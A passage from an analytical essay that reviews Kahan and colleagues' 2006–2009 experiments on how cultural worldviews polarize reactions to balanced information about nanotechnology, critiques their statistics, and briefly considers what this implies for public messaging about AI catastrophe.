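# Balanced Information and Cultural Polarization: The Nanotechnology Experiments and What They Imply for Messages about AI Catastrophe

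## What was believed about risk, values and nanotechnology before the experiments

Risk researchers have long asked whether people come to agree about a new hazard once they hear a fair account of it. Much public communication about science assumes that they will, on the view that people disagree because they know different amounts. Between 2006 and 2009, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues tested that assumption on nanotechnology, which most Americans knew almost nothing about. In the first experiment, people with different values disagreed more after reading the same short, balanced text. The researchers had expected this result based on ideas from anthropology and psychology, though opinion polls had given other observers reason to expect the opposite.

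Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometers wide. In July 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a study of the field at their government's request. They explained that many materials behave differently below about 100 nanometers, because a given mass has more surface area, which can make it more reactive, and because quantum effects begin to change its optical, electrical and magnetic behavior. Uses at the time were modest and included thin coatings, self-cleaning windows, cosmetics and the fine features on computer chips. Targeted drug delivery and very strong materials made of carbon nanotubes were further off.

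The academies traced almost all the health concerns to particles and tubes that are loose rather than fixed inside a material. They thought that at least some of these particles would be more toxic, weight for weight, than larger particles of the same chemical, and that nanotubes might share some of the dangers of asbestos. Another worry was that tiny sensors could be used for covert surveillance. A third was the "grey goo" scenario, in which self-copying machines consume all the matter on the planet, though the academies saw no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future. Few toxicologists had yet published on the inhalation of manufactured nanoparticles, so an honest summary for the public had to leave many questions open.

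### The cultural theory of risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people form beliefs about danger that support the way of life they favor. They explained this through blame. A community that believes some conduct harms everybody has grounds to restrict it and to censure those who engage in it, so beliefs about danger protect some social arrangements and threaten others. On this account, the members of each way of life notice a particular set of dangers and overlook the rest. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan presents his own work as one of several ways to make this theory testable.

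Douglas had sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is the degree to which people depend on one another; where it is weak, they compete and fend for themselves. "Grid" is the degree to which rank, sex, age, office or family decides who may do what. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, made the first attempts to test the theory with surveys around 1990. He built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later a fourth for fatalism. Other researchers found that the answers within each scale correlated poorly, and that it was not unusual for one person to score high on two scales that ought to exclude each other. This spoils the test, because the theory makes no definite prediction about someone who is both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

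Kahan's group replaced Dake's scales with two continuous ones, so that every person occupies a single point on a map. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, define them by the kind of society a person prefers. Hierarchy–egalitarianism runs from a society that distributes opportunities, privileges and duties along fixed lines, such as gender, race and class, to one that ignores such lines. Individualism–communitarianism runs from a society in which individuals look after themselves without collective interference to one that secures its members' basic needs and puts collective interests first. A person's position on the two scales together is that person's worldview. Survey respondents say how far they agree with statements like these:

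| End of the scale | A statement that scores toward it |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
| Egalitarianism | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Individualism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Communitarianism | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

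None of the statements mentions a technology, so a correlation between worldview and fear of nanotechnology cannot come from asking the same thing twice. But several of them would fit easily into a questionnaire about party politics. Kahan and his colleagues acknowledge that worldviews correlate, though imperfectly, with party affiliation. A gap between worldviews can therefore be hard to tell apart from a gap between parties.

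The theory predicts that individualists will doubt claims that an industry is dangerous, because accepting them would justify limits on markets. Hierarchists should doubt them too, because such claims imply that the people in charge have been incompetent or careless. Egalitarians and communitarians should readily believe the same claims, because egalitarians resent commerce and industry as sources of inequality and communitarians associate them with unrestrained self-interest. The researchers suppose that people form these beliefs without conscious calculation.

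Dividing a sample near the middle of each scale yields four types: hierarchical individualists, hierarchical communitarians, egalitarian individualists and egalitarian communitarians. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, expected the sharpest contrast between hierarchical individualists, whose values both incline them to doubt the risks, and egalitarian communitarians, whose values both incline them to worry. In the other two types, one value inclines people toward doubt and the other toward concern. The labels are relative, so a "hierarchist" in these studies is anyone on the hierarchical side of the sample's middle, and many hierarchists hold quite moderate views.

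Under the theory, hierarchists and individualists also have fears, such as disrupted markets, that egalitarians and communitarians tend to dismiss. People divide differently over the dangers of social deviance, with hierarchists and communitarians on one side and egalitarians and individualists on the other. The prediction about nanotechnology therefore depends on people associating it with factories and pollution. Someone who thought of it mainly as a means of government surveillance might react differently, whatever their view of industry.

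### Biased assimilation and affect

Kahan wanted to know how people come to hold beliefs that suit their way of life, and he grants that this interest in psychology conflicts with part of how Douglas and Wildavsky saw their own theory. One answer was biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes or is disposed to believe. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave the classic demonstration in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). Guess and Coppock (2020) later repeated it and describe its procedure in detail.

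The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 who held firm and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. The first card gave only one study's result, and the student rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed his or her mind. A second card described the study's method and some criticisms of it. The student then judged how well conducted and how convincing the study was, wrote down reasons, and rated the change of mind again. The student then repeated these steps with the opposite study.

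Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 on average and the anti-deterrence study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favor of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The intermediate ratings, which are less often mentioned, show that both groups reported shifting in the direction of the evidence when they had seen only a study's results. After the pro-deterrence result, supporters reported moving 1.3 points toward the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points. After the anti-deterrence result, they reported moving 0.7 and 0.9 points away from it. The sharp split came after the students had read the studies' methods and criticisms. This pattern fits the finding of Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*,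 that people scrutinize arguments against their beliefs for longer, try harder to refute them, and end up judging them weaker.

Groups can rate the same evidence differently without polarizing, that is, without moving further apart than they were before. A reader can call a study poor and still move a little toward its conclusion. Guess and Coppock reject the claim that Lord and colleagues' study showed polarization, because it relied on the students' own reports of how their minds had changed and had no comparison group that read nothing.

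The death penalty study had another limit when applied to new technologies, because its subjects already held strong opinions, whereas hardly anybody held strong opinions on nanotechnology. Biased assimilation can divide people on an unfamiliar subject only if they have some other reason to prefer one half of a balanced text to the other. Kahan and colleagues proposed that worldview provides that reason. They also proposed a social motive: people give more credit to information from those who share their values, and are reluctant to disagree with them about facts for fear of losing their support.

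The second psychological factor was affect, the quick good or bad feeling that something arouses. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon and a member of Kahan's group, had long studied how it shapes judgments of risk. For hazards as different as nuclear power, guns and smoking, these feelings are the strongest predictor of whether people think an activity is harmful, and people rely on them most when they have little information or little time. One sign of this is that people who see large benefits in an activity usually see small risks in it. Many things are both very useful and very dangerous, so the pattern suggests that one feeling shapes both judgments. Steven Currall and fellow researchers found the same inverse relation for nanotechnology and took it as evidence that people were weighing risks against benefits in a complex way. Kahan and colleagues thought it simpler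 to assume that people were fitting both estimates to a feeling, though the correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

They saw a possible case of affect influencing policy in Berkeley, California, which in December 2006 became the first government in the United States to regulate nanotechnology. The city required any facility that made or used nanoparticles to report how it would handle them safely. Its hazardous waste director had never heard of the field until the University of California proposed to build a laboratory, and its advisory commission conceded that scientists were only beginning to understand the health effects. The speed of the decision looks emotional, but a considered policy of precaution could also have led the city to act quickly, so the episode illustrates the idea but gives it little support.

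### The familiarity hypothesis and the polls

The rival forecast was that people would come to favor nanotechnology as they learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the published account of the first experiment, calls this the "familiarity hypothesis"; the 2008 working paper calls it the "rational enlightenment" hypothesis. The forecast rested on surveys in which the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it.

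*Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) reviewed the early surveys for a network of science museums. The main American one was a telephone poll of 1,536 adults by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, published in 2004. About four in ten respondents thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and another four in ten thought the two would be equal. People who were more familiar with nanotechnology were more likely to think the benefits would be greater. A British poll commissioned by the two academies found that only 19% could offer any definition of nanotechnology. Of these, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse. In the discussion groups reported in *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (Macoubrie, 2005), the share of participants who expected benefits to exceed risks rose from 16% to 41% after they read background material,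 and fewer were undecided.

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a program of the Wilson Center in Washington, commissioned the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates to survey 1,014 adults in August 2006. Three in ten had heard a lot or some about nanotechnology, and 42% had heard nothing. Because the better informed were more favorable, the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows* concluded that open discussion and information were crucial to building positive sentiment. Academic researchers were often more careful. Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein found that knowledge no longer predicted support once they controlled for demographic and other background differences, and they warned that more factual knowledge would not necessarily bring more support.

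Kahan's group identified selection as the main weakness of the inference. In some polls 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so the remaining fifth were unusual in having learned about it. Whatever led them to read about a new technology, such as a general enthusiasm for science and industry, may also have led them to like it. Familiarity and approval would then be correlated without either causing the other, and the early learners' views would be a poor guide to how everyone else would react. The Hart polls offer some support for this explanation, since men under 50, college graduates and people with higher incomes were the most likely to have heard of nanotechnology.

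Unlike most pollsters, Hart's interviewers asked for people's impression of nanotechnology both before and after reading them a short description of its possible benefits and risks. Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) breaks down the answers from the second survey, conducted in August 2007, by prior awareness. The figures are percentages of each group; the rest thought risks and benefits were about equal or were unsure.

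| Had heard about nanotechnology | Benefits greater, before the text | Risks greater, before | Benefits greater, after | Risks greater, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 51 | 8 | 57 | 8 |
| Some | 42 | 7 | 48 | 11 |
| Just a little | 17 | 8 | 29 | 20 |
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 17 | 31 |

The first column of figures is the most persuasive evidence for the familiarity hypothesis. Much of the slope, though, reflects willingness to give an answer at all, since 76% of those who had heard nothing were unsure. When these people did receive information, more of them moved toward risk than toward benefit. The 2006 survey had shown the same tendency. Among people who had heard nothing, the share who thought the risks greater rose from 4% to 23% after they received information, and the share who thought the benefits greater rose from 3% to 16%. If the unaware had differed from the well informed only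 in lacking information, a balanced description should have made them somewhat more optimistic, as the well informed were. A minute of listening is not equivalent to months of reading, so these results don't rule out the familiarity hypothesis, but they fit better with the suspicion that people who learned about nanotechnology early were a different sort of person.

### Expert-baseline messaging

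Expert-baseline messaging treats experts' understanding of a hazard as the standard and tries to bring lay people's understanding closer to it. It comes from the mental-models approach to risk communication, in which researchers map what experts know about a hazard, interview members of the public to find gaps and mistakes in their understanding, and write messages to fill the gaps and correct the mistakes. A campaign to tell the public what experts think about AI catastrophe (harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control) would follow the same plan. Most of the people it reached would not have studied the subject, and they would already differ in how they feel about industry, regulation and expert authority. Its success would depend on whether they respond to the experts' account in much the same way or judge it by those prior feelings, as Kahan's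 group expected people to do with nanotechnology.

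## The first experiment, December 2006: what was done, what was found and how strong it is

Kahan's group ran its first nanotechnology experiment as an online survey of about 1,850 American adults between December 14 and 28, 2006. The group described it in two working papers, one in 2007 and one in 2008, and in a letter to *Nature Nanotechnology*, published online in December 2008 and in print in 2009. All three use the same survey responses, so they are one piece of evidence, though they present it quite differently.

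### What people read and what they answered

The survey firm Knowledge Networks drew the sample from a standing panel of about 40,000 people, who took three or four surveys a month in return for internet access and other compensation. Each participant in the experiment answered about 50 questions, including those on worldview, in roughly ten minutes.

Everyone read a two-sentence definition. It described nanotechnology as the ability to measure, see, predict and make things at the scale of atoms and molecules, and said that the resulting materials can behave very differently from normal-sized ones. People then reported how much they had heard about nanotechnology before that day. About 1,500 immediately gave their opinion of it. The other 350 or so first read two more paragraphs adapted from the Hart survey, each about 70 words long, in random order.

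The paragraph on benefits began with products that nanomaterials could make stronger, lighter or more effective, such as food containers that kill bacteria, clothing that resists stains, sporting goods, computers and sunscreen. It then covered possible advances in medicine, environmental cleanup, national security and cheap energy. The paragraph on risks began with the caveat that research was not yet conclusive. It then described the concern that the properties that make nanomaterials useful might also make them harmful to people who breathe them in or to the environment. Its last sentence stated that invisible monitoring devices could threaten national security and personal privacy.

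The two paragraphs are balanced in that they have similar lengths and include no judgment about whether the benefits or the risks are greater. They are less alike in content, since the benefits are mostly familiar goods and the risks are tentative and rather abstract. Everyone in the information group read both paragraphs in full, so the experiment can't show which sentences mattered. Individualists may have liked the consumer goods, for instance, or worried about the monitoring devices.

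The main question was whether the risks would greatly outweigh the benefits (scored 1), the risks would slightly outweigh the benefits (2), the benefits would slightly outweigh the risks (3), or the benefits would greatly outweigh the risks (4). A higher score is more favorable, and the midpoint is 2.5. There was no option for "about equal", and the researchers told people who were unsure to skip the question.

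Kahan and colleagues compared separate groups because they thought that people who answered the same question twice, as in the Hart surveys, might change their answers just to seem open-minded. This meant they never observed anyone change an opinion. They inferred the effect of the text from the difference between two groups that should otherwise have been alike. The working papers don't describe how the researchers assigned people to the groups, but similar shares of the two groups (81% and 78%) said, before any text was shown, that they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

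The group that did not read the text was much larger because the researchers wanted to use it to describe American opinion in general and detect small influences on it. They expected 350 people who read the text to be enough to reveal polarization. Brief accounts of the study often leave out the group sizes. The Cultural Cognition Project's web summary of *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* gives a sample of 1,850 and then describes how "subjects" polarized when exposed to balanced information, and the abstract of the 2008 working paper gives only the total of 1,862. A reader could easily conclude that everyone in the sample had read the two paragraphs, when fewer than one in five had. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, reprint a plain-language report on the experiment that clearly states the figure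 of 350.

### Opinions without the balanced text

Of the people who read only the definition, 53% had heard nothing about nanotechnology before and 28% had heard just a little. Even so, 89% of this group answered the risk–benefit question, and more saw net benefit (53%) than net risk (36%).

The researchers took this as a sign that people form opinions of a new technology almost instantly. That may be right, but the survey also made it easy to answer. In the Hart survey, 47% had been unsure, and Kahan and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to their two-sentence definition. The lack of a middle option may also have contributed, because someone with no real view had to pick a side or skip the question. The 89% therefore measures how many people were willing to answer, and some of those answers were probably close to guesses.

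Affect, or how nanotechnology made people feel, was the best predictor of their answers. The survey measured it on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers used a regression, which estimates the influence of each factor while holding the others constant. The model explained 18% of the variation in people's answers without affect and 29% with it. The coefficient for affect was −0.33, meaning that people with better feelings saw less risk relative to benefit. The coefficient for prior familiarity was about half as large, at −0.16, and all the others were smaller than 0.1 in absolute value.

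A regression on answers from a single survey can't establish the claim in Kahan and Rejeski's brief that affect is the largest determinant of attitudes toward the risks of nanotechnology. People reported their feelings and their judgment of risk in the same short block of questions, and the two questions are close in meaning. Someone who had just concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks would naturally report a good feeling. The result fits the theory that quick feelings shape judgments of risk, but it would look much the same if the judgments had shaped the feelings.

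Worldview predicted very little at this stage, and some of the relationships contradicted the theory. Individualists felt slightly better about nanotechnology, as the researchers had expected, but hierarchists and political conservatives felt slightly worse. On the risk–benefit question, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 and egalitarian communitarians 2.73, so the group that the theory predicted would worry most was, if anything, a little more favorable. The only significant difference among the four types was between egalitarian individualists, at 2.56, and egalitarian communitarians, and it was also the opposite of what the theory predicted.

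### How the groups moved apart

The text had no effect on average opinion. The mean was 2.66 among people who read only the definition and 2.65 among those who also read about risks and benefits. Kahan and colleagues calculate that they had a better than 90% chance of detecting even a small effect, so this result is fairly secure. But the stable average concealed movement in opposite directions:

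| Group | Definition only | With balanced text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
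| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The researchers measured polarization as a difference in differences, which is the gap between two groups when given the text minus the gap when not given it. Among people given the text, hierarchists scored 0.14 higher than egalitarians (2.72 − 2.58). Among people not given it, hierarchists scored 0.03 lower (2.64 − 2.67). The difference in differences is therefore 0.14 − (−0.03), or 0.17. The next table applies the same calculation to the other pairs. Its last column gives the significance reported in the 2007 paper, which is the probability of a result at least this large in the predicted direction if the text had no effect.

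| Groups compared | Gap, definition only | Gap, balanced text | Difference in differences | Reported significance (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchists minus egalitarians | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 | p ≤ .10 |
| Individualists minus communitarians | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 | p ≤ .05 |
| Hierarchical individualists minus egalitarian communitarians | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 | p ≤ .05 |
| Hierarchical individualists minus hierarchical communitarians | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.32 | p ≤ .05 |
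| Conservatives minus liberals | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 | p ≤ .05 |
| White minus Black respondents | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.39 | p ≤ .05 |
| Republicans minus Democrats | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | p = .11 |
| Men minus women | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | p = .11 |
| White men minus white women | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.06 | p = .34 |

The three main worldview comparisons all came out as the researchers predicted, but the differences were small. The largest gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians was 0.24, about a quarter of the distance between two neighboring answers. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology*, the announcement that accompanied the letter, reported that people with egalitarian or communitarian values tend to see the risks as outweighing the benefits. The group means don't support this. Egalitarian communitarians who read the text were less favorable than hierarchical individualists,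 but they still averaged 2.57, just on the favorable side of the midpoint.

The results for hierarchical communitarians also fit the theory poorly. Their mixed values should have put them somewhere in the middle, but after reading the text they were the least favorable group, at 2.47. Communitarians scored 0.16 lower with the text whether they were hierarchical or egalitarian, so the hierarchy scale made no difference to the text's effect among them. It seems to have mattered only among individualists. Most of the polarization in this experiment was between individualists and communitarians.

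Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by contrasting three accounts of how people judge risk. If people weigh information rationally, the researchers argue, their values may affect how much they care about safety but give them no reason to draw different factual conclusions from the same text. If common mental errors distort their judgment, people with different values should make similar errors. The researchers therefore favor a third account, in which people consider what a belief about a risk implies for how society should be organized and adopt the belief that best expresses their identity. The contrast is a little too sharp, because people with different background beliefs about industry might reasonably read the same sentences differently.

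Unlike Lord and colleagues in the death penalty study, the researchers did not ask participants how convincing they found the evidence, so the experiment did not observe their reasoning. Biased assimilation would produce the pattern in the table, but so would several other processes. For example, people might have paid attention to different sentences, or the text might have led them for the first time to associate nanotechnology with industry and pollution, on which they already had views.

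That last possibility matters because the worldview groups did not disagree beforehand in the way the theory predicts. Kahan presents this as an extension of earlier work. In his account, most participants had no prior belief about nanotechnology, but their predisposition toward risk in general was enough to bias how they took in the information. On this reading, the text let people recognize which side was theirs. If so, the experiment shows how disagreement can begin, but it is weaker evidence about topics on which people have already taken sides.

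### Where the 86% and 23% come from

The 2009 letter includes a figure that makes the result look far larger. In the figure, 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians see more benefit than risk without balanced information. With it, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians do.

According to a note to the same figure in Kahan's later chapter, the researchers produced these numbers with a logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of one of two answers, in this case that the benefits outweigh the risks. The model took account of worldviews, prior familiarity and whether a person had received the text. The researchers then used it to simulate the answers of people with each worldview, holding prior familiarity constant. The percentages are therefore predictions for hypothetical people, not counts of the answers that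 actual hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians gave.

Arithmetic confirms that 23% can't be the share of egalitarian communitarians in the 2007 table who saw net benefit. With that share, their average score would be highest if everyone who saw net benefit chose the most favorable answer, worth 4 points, and everyone else chose the milder of the two risk answers, worth 2 points. That average would be 0.23 × 4 + 0.77 × 2, or 2.46, but their actual average was 2.57.

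The starting point of 61%, however, agrees well with the raw answers. Among hierarchical individualists who read only the definition, 54% saw net benefit and 34% net risk. Excluding those who were unsure, 61% saw net benefit. The same calculation for egalitarian communitarians gives 62%. Only the change after reading looks so much larger in the simulation than in the means.

The change of units explains only a small part of this discrepancy, because a modest gap on a four-point scale can sound larger as a percentage. Among people who read only the definition, men and women differed by 0.31 on the scale, and 59% of men and 47% of women saw net benefit. At that rate, the gap of 0.24 between the two worldview types would correspond to about 10 percentage points, compared with 63 in the simulation.

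The rest must come from the model and the people it describes. Splitting each worldview scale at its median counts half of the sample as hierarchical and half as individualist, so each type includes many people with moderate views. A simulation can use people with much stronger views, but Kahan's chapter doesn't state which worldview scores the researchers used. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of each half is about 0.8 standard deviations from the middle. Choosing people two standard deviations out would then multiply the gap by about 2.5, to something like 25 points, if the effect grows steadily along the scale. A gap of 63 points would require even more extreme people, or an effect of the text that grows faster toward the ends of the scales. Another simulation in the same chapter, of familiarity with nanotechnology, goes as far as the 99th percentile of individualism.

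A regression is the better way to test whether the text had different effects on people with different values because, as Kahan points out, splitting a continuous scale into groups discards information and can introduce bias. The chapter marks the changes between conditions as significant at the 5% level. But the figures of 86% and 23% overstate the effect among ordinary members of each group, for whom the difference was modest.

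### How strong the statistical evidence is

The weakest part of the design is the small information group, which had 350 people. Splitting it at the median leaves about 175 on each side, and dividing it into four types leaves fewer than 90 in each. Averages from groups this small vary a good deal by chance.

The working papers don't report how widely the answers were spread, but a standard deviation of 0.9 is plausible for a four-point scale on which all four answers are common. Under that assumption, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) for a median split is 0.9 × √(1/750 + 1/750 + 1/175 + 1/175), or about 0.11. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the small group. The 2007 paper allows a rough check, because men and women are also two groups of nearly equal size. Its difference in differences of 0.15 between them, with a one-tailed p of .11, implies a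 standard error of about 0.12. The weights that the researchers applied to make the sample representative could account for the slight increase.

The estimate for individualists and communitarians is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.51. This is reasonably good evidence that the text divided them, though the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. The interval for hierarchists and egalitarians runs from about −0.07 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with no polarization between them. The estimate for hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians is 0.32, but its standard error is larger, at about 0.17 if the four types are equal in size, and its interval just includes zero.

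The reported significance levels look better than this because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Kahan and colleagues justify these tests by saying they had predicted the direction of each difference in advance. Both the theory and their own analysis of the Hart data, in which Republicans and Democrats differed significantly after hearing about risks and benefits, supported those predictions. But a one-tailed test is most defensible when an opposite result would be of no interest or is hard to imagine, and several results in this survey went the opposite way, including the effects of hierarchy and conservatism on affect. With two-tailed tests and a standard error of 0.12, the p-values would be about .02 for individualists against communitarians, .16 for hierarchists against egalitarians and .06 for the two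 combined types.

The paper also treats a one-tailed p of .10 as significant. The comparison of hierarchists with egalitarians meets only this standard, and the comparisons by party and by sex, at .11, narrowly miss it. These results are too close to support the conclusion that the text divided hierarchists from egalitarians but not Republicans from Democrats. The paper is also wrong to say that there is an 89% likelihood that the party effect is real. A p-value of .11 means that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in the predicted direction, 11% of the time. The probability that the effect is real also depends on how plausible it was to begin with, which the p-value doesn't take into account.

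The number of comparisons is another concern, because the 2007 paper tests about a dozen pairs of groups. If the text had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be nearly an even chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. Seven comparisons are significant at that level, more than chance would normally produce, but they are far from independent. All of them rely on the same 350 readers, and worldview overlaps with ideology and race. Three of the seven compare Black respondents with white respondents or with white men or women. Black respondents made up about 10% of the sample, so these three results depend on the answers of roughly 35 Black respondents who read the text.

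The two groups also differ in who answered. The share who were unsure was 11% without the text and 5% with it. The averages leave out unsure people, so the information group's averages include some people whose counterparts in the other group are missing. They make up about 6% of those who answered after reading. Even if, among these people, hierarchical individualists were a full point more favorable than egalitarian communitarians, they would add only about 0.06 to the gap between the two types, a fifth of the 0.32. That part of the apparent polarization would come from people forming an opinion for the first time. It would not be purely an error, since information helps people form opinions.

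*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* calls the results "strong evidence" that cultural cognition is likely to shape public attitudes. That is too confident for one experiment with 350 readers. There is moderately good evidence that this text moved individualists and communitarians in opposite directions, but weak evidence that hierarchy had any effect of its own. The researchers were more cautious about the future. They thought people outside the laboratory would choose sources that suited their values and so might divide more sharply, as they had over nuclear power, but said repeatedly that this was not inevitable.

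### Whether familiarity leads to approval

The experiment also tested the familiarity hypothesis, and here its evidence is stronger. As in earlier polls, people who already knew something about nanotechnology liked it. Among those who read only the definition, 81% of people who had heard some or a lot saw net benefit and 17% saw net risk. Among those who had heard little or nothing, the figures were 47% and 40%. (The text of the 2008 working paper reverses the 81% and 17%, and its table of means swaps the labels for familiar and unfamiliar people. The 2007 paper has both right.)

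The balanced text did not make people who had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology more favorable. They averaged 2.51 with only the definition and 2.50 with the balanced text. About 270 of them were in the information group, enough for a fairly precise estimate. Assuming the same spread of answers as before, the data rule out an increase of much more than 0.1. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar people was about 0.7, so the text closed at most about a seventh of it.

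The gap shrank a little, but only because people already familiar with nanotechnology were less favorable when they had read the text. Those who had heard a lot about nanotechnology averaged 3.33 without the text and 3.14 with it. This difference was not significant, and the familiarity hypothesis would not predict it.

In the 2008 working paper, Kahan and colleagues added an argument based on the survey's questions about other risks. People familiar with nanotechnology were less worried about nearly all of them, from nuclear power and guns in private hands to mad cow disease, the internet and same-sex marriage. Knowing about nanotechnology can't be the reason someone is less worried about mad cow disease, so some other characteristic must make certain people both less worried in general and more likely to have read about nanotechnology. That characteristic may well explain their view of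 nanotechnology too.

To look for this characteristic, the researchers examined who was familiar with nanotechnology. Men, white people, more educated people and individualists were more likely to be familiar with it. Hierarchy by itself was associated with less familiarity, but people who were both hierarchical and individualistic were especially likely to know about the subject. The researchers concluded that individualism was one influence on both familiarity and approval. In the 2008 announcement, Kahan said that those who drew the familiarity hypothesis from polls had been "confusing cause with effect".

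Their own estimates suggest that worldview plays a small part in this for most people. The 2008 paper uses its model to predict the chance that various people would have heard some or a lot about nanotechnology:

| Hypothetical person | Chance of having heard some or a lot |
|---|---|
| African American, otherwise average | 10% |
| White communitarian | 15% |
| White individualist | 18% |
| White individualist with a bachelor's degree | 29% |
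| White individualist woman with a doctorate | 41% |
| White individualist man with a doctorate | 63% |

Going from a white communitarian to a white individualist adds only three percentage points. The large increases come from education and sex. In Kahan's chapter, the predicted increase from individualism is 19.5 points among hierarchists at the very top of the individualism scale, but few people are that extreme.

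More seriously, the measured characteristics do not explain the link between familiarity and approval. The regression in the 2007 paper controlled for sex, race, education, worldview, politics and concern about environmental risks. Before the researchers added affect, prior familiarity was still by far the strongest predictor of a favorable view. If individualism or education were the common cause, controlling for them should have greatly weakened the link. Some other characteristic may be responsible, and an interest in new technology is an obvious candidate. Kahan spoke of people who are "enthused by technology" learning about it first. But the survey didn't measure this interest, and Kahan and colleagues admitted in 2007 that they still did not know what led people both to like nanotechnology and to learn about it.

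The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a short, fair summary makes uninformed people more favorable. Like the Hart surveys, it can't rule out that views change more slowly with longer experience, such as using products that contain nanomaterials or studying a related science.

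## The follow-up experiments of 2007 to 2009: who speaks and which uses are mentioned

In the 2006 experiment, the balanced text had no named author and mentioned many uses of nanotechnology. Outside a survey, people more often hear about a technology from someone in particular, or in connection with a single product or purpose. In the summer of 2007, Kahan's group varied who made the arguments, and in April 2008 they varied which use of nanotechnology a news story emphasized. They hoped to find ways to inform people without dividing them. The first experiment gave them a promising idea, though the evidence for it is weaker than they implied in their summaries. The second produced two results they had not expected and could not fully explain.

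### Two arguments with no names attached

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) surveyed about 1,600 American adults between June and August 2007 for the messenger experiment, which they describe in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*. The participants came from the same standing panel as in 2006. In stage 1, about 400 people read only a short definition of nanotechnology. About 400 others also read two opposed arguments, with no indication of who had written them.

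The argument for continuing development repeated the benefits listed in the 2006 text. It also included the claim that government could study and monitor the industry, but that restrictive rules would discourage investment and so harm society. The argument for suspending development repeated the possible hazards, and its conclusion was that it was common sense to resolve them before allowing companies to sell products.

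Everyone then rated seven statements on a six-point agreement scale. The researchers averaged the ratings so that a higher score means more concern about risk, the opposite of the 2006 scale. The midpoint is 3.5. The table gives the gaps between groups, and its small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Groups compared | Gap, no arguments | Gap, two arguments | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
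| Communitarians minus individualists | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Egalitarians minus hierarchists | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Democrats minus Republicans | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Women minus men | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Nonwhite minus white respondents | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| High minus low fear of environmental risks | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Average opinion again barely changed, at 3.64 without the arguments and 3.66 with them. Individualists and communitarians moved apart, as they had in 2006, while hierarchists and egalitarians barely did. Finding the same pattern again, in a slightly larger group of readers, strengthens the case that information about nanotechnology divides people mainly by how individualist they are. In the researchers' own data, conservatives were on average slightly more worried than liberals, and the gap was the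 same with and without the arguments. This contradicts their statement that a gulf emerged between the two groups.

The new scale is a less pure measure of cultural cognition than the 2006 question because four of its seven statements concern policy. One says that government should prohibit commercial development until studies have shown how to control the risks. An individualist who thinks nanotechnology is quite dangerous may still reject that statement out of dislike for government restrictions. Some of the gap could therefore reflect disagreement about what government should do rather than bias about facts.

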